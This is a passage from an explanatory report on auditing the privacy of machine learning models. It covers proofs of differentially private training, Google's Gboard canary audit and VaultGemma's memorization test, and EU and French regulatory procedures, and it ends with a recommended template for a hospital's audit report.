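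Bell and colleagues reduce the auditor's work for models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution. Their algorithm works in phases on separate parts of the data and adds noise to each phase's solution. To check a solution, the auditor only needs to confirm that the gradient there is close to zero, which means that the solution is nearly the best one, however the hospital found it. For 2,000 patients, the auditor would check 2,000 gradients and the noise from 11 phases. With DP-SGD and 20 passes through the data, the auditor would have to check about 40,000 gradients.

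In a test on a dataset the size of MNIST, the proof took three hours on a laptop. The method doesn't work for training a whole neural network. It is meant to let the public check the result, but the version tested convinces only an auditor who takes part.

### What a proof of training leaves untested

A proof of training shows that the developer followed the agreed procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure gives the stated ε. Cebere and colleagues make this point about such proofs in general, and Shamsabadi and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of the privacy accounting from their work.

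Shamsabadi and colleagues' system shuffles the data and divides it into batches, but calculates ε with a method that assumes Poisson sampling, a mismatch that *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* examined. A hospital could therefore receive a valid certificate for an ε that is too low. The researchers say they could add Poisson sampling with negligible overhead, which would remove this particular problem.

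The proof also covers only what happens after the developer commits to a dataset. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest developer can exploit it to give people much weaker protection than the certificate states. An auditor would need an independent way to check the dataset, such as comparing a sample of it with the hospital's original records.

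An auditor should therefore still attack an algorithm that comes with a proof of training. This doesn't require the hospital's data or model. As in the shuffling audits, a regulator could test a simplified algorithm that uses the agreed noise and batches.

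## How do developers and regulators use audit results?

Developers mostly publish audit results as supporting evidence when they introduce a model. European regulators use them to help decide whether data protection law applies to the model. Neither group has settled on a score a model must reach.

In their guidance, Ponomareva and colleagues make an audit a condition of using or sharing synthetic data, even data with a DP guarantee.

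### Canaries on simulated phones

In 2020, Google used federated learning on real phones with Spanish text to train a next-word prediction model for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit of the live training system. The researchers trusted the server but worried about attackers who had the finished model, because a keyboard model goes to millions of phones and nobody can control who examines it.

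Each round averaged the updates from 20,000 phones. Clipping kept any one phone from moving the average by more than 0.00004, and the server added noise with a standard deviation of 0.000032 to each weight. Training took 2,000 rounds, or about three weeks.

The auditors added 189 simulated phones to the real ones. Each simulated phone held 200 sentences, a mixture of public text and copies of a canary. Each of the 27 canaries was five Spanish words picked at random, such as "domicilio mariposa haberlo cercanas partido". The auditors varied how many phones shared a canary and how many copies each phone held. The simulated phones were always available, so each took part about 1,150 times, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone.

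After training, the auditors gave the model the first two words of each canary and ran two tests. The first ranked the canary's last three words against two million random endings by how likely the model found them. A rank of 1 means the model assigned the canary's ending a higher probability than any of the random ones. This test imitates an attacker who already suspects a phrase and wants to confirm it. The second test searched for the model's five most likely completions and checked whether the canary was among them. An attacker could run this search without already suspecting a particular phrase.

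| Phones sharing the canary | Copies on each phone | Ranks of the three canaries | Canaries the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 637,000; 1,550,000; 1,600,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 281,000; 308,000; 1,370,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 |
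| 16 | 14 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |

The search never recovered a phrase that only one phone held, even when that phone contained nothing else. It recovered every phrase that 16 phones repeated many times. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a keyboard may need to learn phrases that many people use. Learning a shared phrase is reasonable if it is slang, but not if it is a family's secret.

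They conclude that the model shows very little unintended memorization. This is fair for extraction, but the ranks also suggest a weaker leak. When 16 phones held one copy each, all three canaries ranked in the top 129,000. If training had left no trace, the chance of all three ranking that high would be about 1 in 3,700, or roughly 1 in 400 after allowing for the nine groups in the table. An attacker who suspected one of those phrases would have gained some evidence from the model that it was in the training data.

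### An audit in place of an epsilon

Google's team used this audit because they couldn't prove a specific ε. The proof requires the server to choose phones uniformly at random from a population of known size. In practice, phones connected only when they were idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and the server limited how often each phone could return. The team declined to claim a specific ε. Their best estimate of the population was 4 million phones, which would have given an ε of 5.36 if the other assumptions had held. It would have been 9.86 with 2 million phones and 3.27 with 10 million.

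The audit therefore supported the more modest claim that the whole system, including any bugs and broken assumptions, didn't memorize rare phrases in a realistic setting. In a test with real users, the first suggestion from a model trained by this method was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the old model. The team didn't set a pass mark for the audit, so it isn't clear what result would have stopped them. They ran it only once, because a repeat would have taken another three weeks of training on people's phones, and they acknowledge that a cleverer attack might find more.

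Google later supplied the missing proof by training keyboard models with a different algorithm, whose guarantee doesn't need uniform sampling of phones, as described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) listed "auditability and verifiability" among Gboard's privacy principles and described publishing the key algorithms as one way to meet that principle. Publishing them lets outsiders check the proof, but it doesn't replace testing the running system with an attack.

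### The memorization test for VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, had a proven privacy guarantee from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they used differential privacy throughout pretraining, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion.

VaultGemma's developers tested whether the model would repeat its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. A continuation counted as memorized if it matched exactly or differed by at most 10% in edit distance. They found no memorized text in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

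The comparison with the other Gemmas shows that the test can detect memorization when it exists. But finding no matches in a million samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences of the length the model used, so that rate could mean almost 40,000 memorized sequences. This figure is rough because the team spread the samples evenly over the sources of text. Any assurance about the sequences that weren't sampled has to come from the proof.

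The test also provides little evidence about whether ε is really 2, because even a much larger ε can prevent extraction. To check the stated ε, an auditor would need a membership test with canaries.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated copies as separate sequences. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data. Suppose a document contains a phone number with seven unguessable digits, which a model not trained on it would have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing. With one copy in the training data, the guarantee limits that chance to less than one in a million. With seven copies, the effective ε is 14 and the limit rises to about 12%. The real risk may be far smaller, but a reader who saw only "ε = 2" would not know how much repeated copies weaken the guarantee.

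Google released VaultGemma's weights publicly and can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, so resistance to extraction is especially important. The memorization result accompanied the release, but Sinha and colleagues don't say what memorization rate would have led Google to withhold the weights.

Privacy protection can make a model less accurate. VaultGemma, which was trained with this protection, answered 11% of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate when writing about science, averaging 39.5% for factual accuracy against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe. Still, a developer deciding whether to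 release a private model needs both the privacy and the accuracy results.

### When does EU law cover a model?

A hospital in the EU would also have to work out whether its model counts as personal data. If it does, the hospital and anyone who uses the model have duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, such as informing people and keeping the model secure. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

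The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national regulators apply the law consistently, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or others, including people not meant to have access, are reasonably likely to use.

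What counts as reasonable depends on cost, time, available technology and any other information the attacker could get. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a few employees can use. Some models can't pass at all, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

A model's result on a test of ε doesn't determine its result on this test. An auditor who inserts gradients during training might disprove a claim of ε = 1 without showing that any outsider could identify a patient, and a model that satisfies ε = 8 could still let an insurer identify some patients cheaply. The EDPB's standard applies to every person, so a low average attack success rate isn't enough if a few patients are as exposed as those Knolle and colleagues found.

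A small, correctly proved ε fits the legal standard better than a failed attack because it limits the risk to everyone in the data. But the EDPB doesn't say how small ε has to be, and it doesn't treat DP, or any other single measure, as conclusive.

The EDPB considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then shows that the model is anonymous, the GDPR wouldn't apply to the model's later use, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect that use. This gives such a developer a strong reason to choose weak attacks for its audit, so regulators should look closely at which ones it ran.

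In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it depends more on whether the organisation holding the data could identify someone. The test in the EDPB's 2024 opinion also covers what other people could do, so the amendment could make it easier for some organisations to treat a model as anonymous. The hospital should check whether the amendment has taken effect before relying on that opinion.

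### The French regulator's method

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) applies to anyone who trains a model on personal data. In outline, the developer does the following:

1. Look for signs that the model may have memorized people's data. These include names or exact birth dates, rare or duplicated records, a large model relative to its data, overfitting, training without DP, and published attacks on similar models.
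2. Decide which attacks someone could reasonably carry out.
3. Run those attacks, starting with the easiest.
4. If one succeeds, either stop and assume that an attacker could extract every type of training data just as easily, or continue with harder attacks to find out which types are really at risk.
5. Document the analysis and repeat it regularly as attacks improve.

One sign can be enough to require an attack test, but a model with none of them may still need one. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from pollution, location and medical history. Some areas have few patients, and the rarity of their records is enough to make testing necessary. The hospital's model of a rare heart disease would almost certainly need a test for the same reason.

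The choice in step 4 matters when a model was trained on different kinds of data. In another of CNIL's examples, a hospital pretrains a language model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or use stronger attacks to find out whether they are. Stopping early saves work only if the hospital accepts that the GDPR applies, because to call the model anonymous it would have to show that every reasonable attack fails.

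CNIL warns that resistance to one technique doesn't show resistance to another, even when both are attacks of the same type. A developer therefore can't satisfy the regulator by running only one attack of each type, such as one membership attack and one reconstruction attack. The warning matches the evidence on defences such as HAMP, which looked strong against LiRA until researchers adapted the attack.

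If the model isn't anonymous, the developer can put it inside a system that limits access or filters outputs, then claim that using the system falls outside the GDPR. CNIL always requires attack tests for this claim. The tests must include attempts to obtain the model itself, because an attacker who has the weights can bypass the filter.

### If a later attack succeeds

An audit done in good faith can still be wrong. If someone later extracts personal data from a model its developer considered anonymous, CNIL expects the developer to prevent further exploitation of the weakness and, where possible, investigate who has already exploited it. The developer must also determine whether a data breach occurred. If so, it must document the breach, notify CNIL within 72 hours if people may be at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high.

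CNIL says that a developer may escape liability for an attack if the developer carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, the attack came from an unforeseeable advance, and the developer responded properly. A developer who ignored a published attack would have trouble showing that it was unforeseeable, so the date of the audit and the list of attacks considered could matter years later. Even a developer who avoids liability could have to retrain or remove the model, since CNIL can order either in serious cases.

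### A public audit library

Smaller organisations may struggle to carry out this procedure. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) attributes this to scattered research, experimental code that companies can't easily use, and the lack of a standard way to write privacy tests. PANAME is a project to build a shared software library for such tests, at least partly open source. CNIL launched it in June 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency, a publicly funded privacy research project, and PEReN, a government unit of digital experts that is writing most of the library.

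In early 2026, the partners invited organisations across the EU to test the library without pay, starting with a workshop on 13 April. The invitation, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), describes membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference attacks. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of someone's record tries different values for a missing detail, such as income, to see which makes the model most confident. The partners asked whether testers could load their models directly, connect through an internal interface or supply saved predictions, and whether they could provide shadow models.

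They planned to publish the library in autumn 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December. A common tool should make results easier to compare than the separate packages now available do. But it could also encourage developers to run only the attacks it includes, which CNIL's warning suggests would not be enough.

### Judging the guarantee instead of the attack

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is for organisations that have to judge a differential privacy (DP) guarantee, including one from a vendor. It starts from the mathematical claim and covers DP in general, but it isn't a procedure for attacking models.

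In the draft version, Near and Darais (2023) treat privacy guarantees as not directly comparable when they protect different units, so VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence can't be ranked against the keyboard model's hypothetical ε of 5.36 per user. They also point out that differential privacy doesn't protect the original data in storage, so a breach there would nullify the guarantee.

NIST's guidelines recommend existing libraries over new code, because differential privacy is as easy to get wrong as cryptography. This is sensible, but Cebere and colleagues found privacy violations in several established libraries, so a buyer should still ask for test results. Near and Darais describe the guidelines as a first step towards standards that would allow certification. Until such a standard exists, a vendor's claim to follow the guidelines does not mean that its product has passed a test.

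NIST's guidelines in the US and CNIL's method in France would catch different mistakes. Someone following NIST's guidelines might notice that the hospital's ε covers admissions instead of patients, which no attack on single admissions would reveal. CNIL's method might show that an insurer can identify patients even though the privacy guarantee is true.

### What an audit report should contain

A useful audit report gives readers enough detail to decide whether the result applies to their question. The table lists what the hospital could include, based on these cases and documents.

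| Field | What the hospital would record | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Version, training settings and a hash of the weights | CNIL expects regular reviews, and any change to the model may need a new test |
| Privacy claim | ε, δ and whether they cover an admission, a patient or a household | Near and Darais show that ε alone can't be compared |
| Assumptions behind the proof | How training chose its batches, and what nobody could verify | Google's keyboard team had no firm ε because of such assumptions |
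| Attackers | What an insurer, an employee and a thief could each see and know | The EDPB includes people who shouldn't have access |
| Exposed records | Numbers of rare, duplicated and directly identifying records | CNIL treats these as signs of memorization |
| Attacks | Every attack tried, in order of difficulty, including failures and those left out | Resisting one attack doesn't show resistance to another |
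| Canaries | Their design, number, copies and how often training used them | In the keyboard audit, these details decided whether the model memorized a phrase |
| Results | Raw counts, error rates, confidence bounds and how the auditors chose thresholds | Readers can then recalculate the bound on ε |
| Most exposed people | Results for individual patients as well as the average | The EDPB's test applies to every person |
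| Comparison model | The same attacks on a version without protection | VaultGemma's zero means more because other Gemmas failed the test |
| Decision | Pass marks set in advance, remaining risks and who approved the release | Neither of Google's reports gives a pass mark |
| Next review | A date, events that would bring it forward and a contact for reporting leaks | CNIL recommends planning for later breaches |

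The hospital should share enough of this report for other hospitals to check its claim. CNIL recommends this for systems built around a model that isn't anonymous, and calls it good practice for anonymous models. But a successful attack may produce real patient data, and CNIL notes that the testing itself can fall under the GDPR. The public version should describe any recovered records without reproducing them, and the hospital should store those records securely, with access limited to the auditors.
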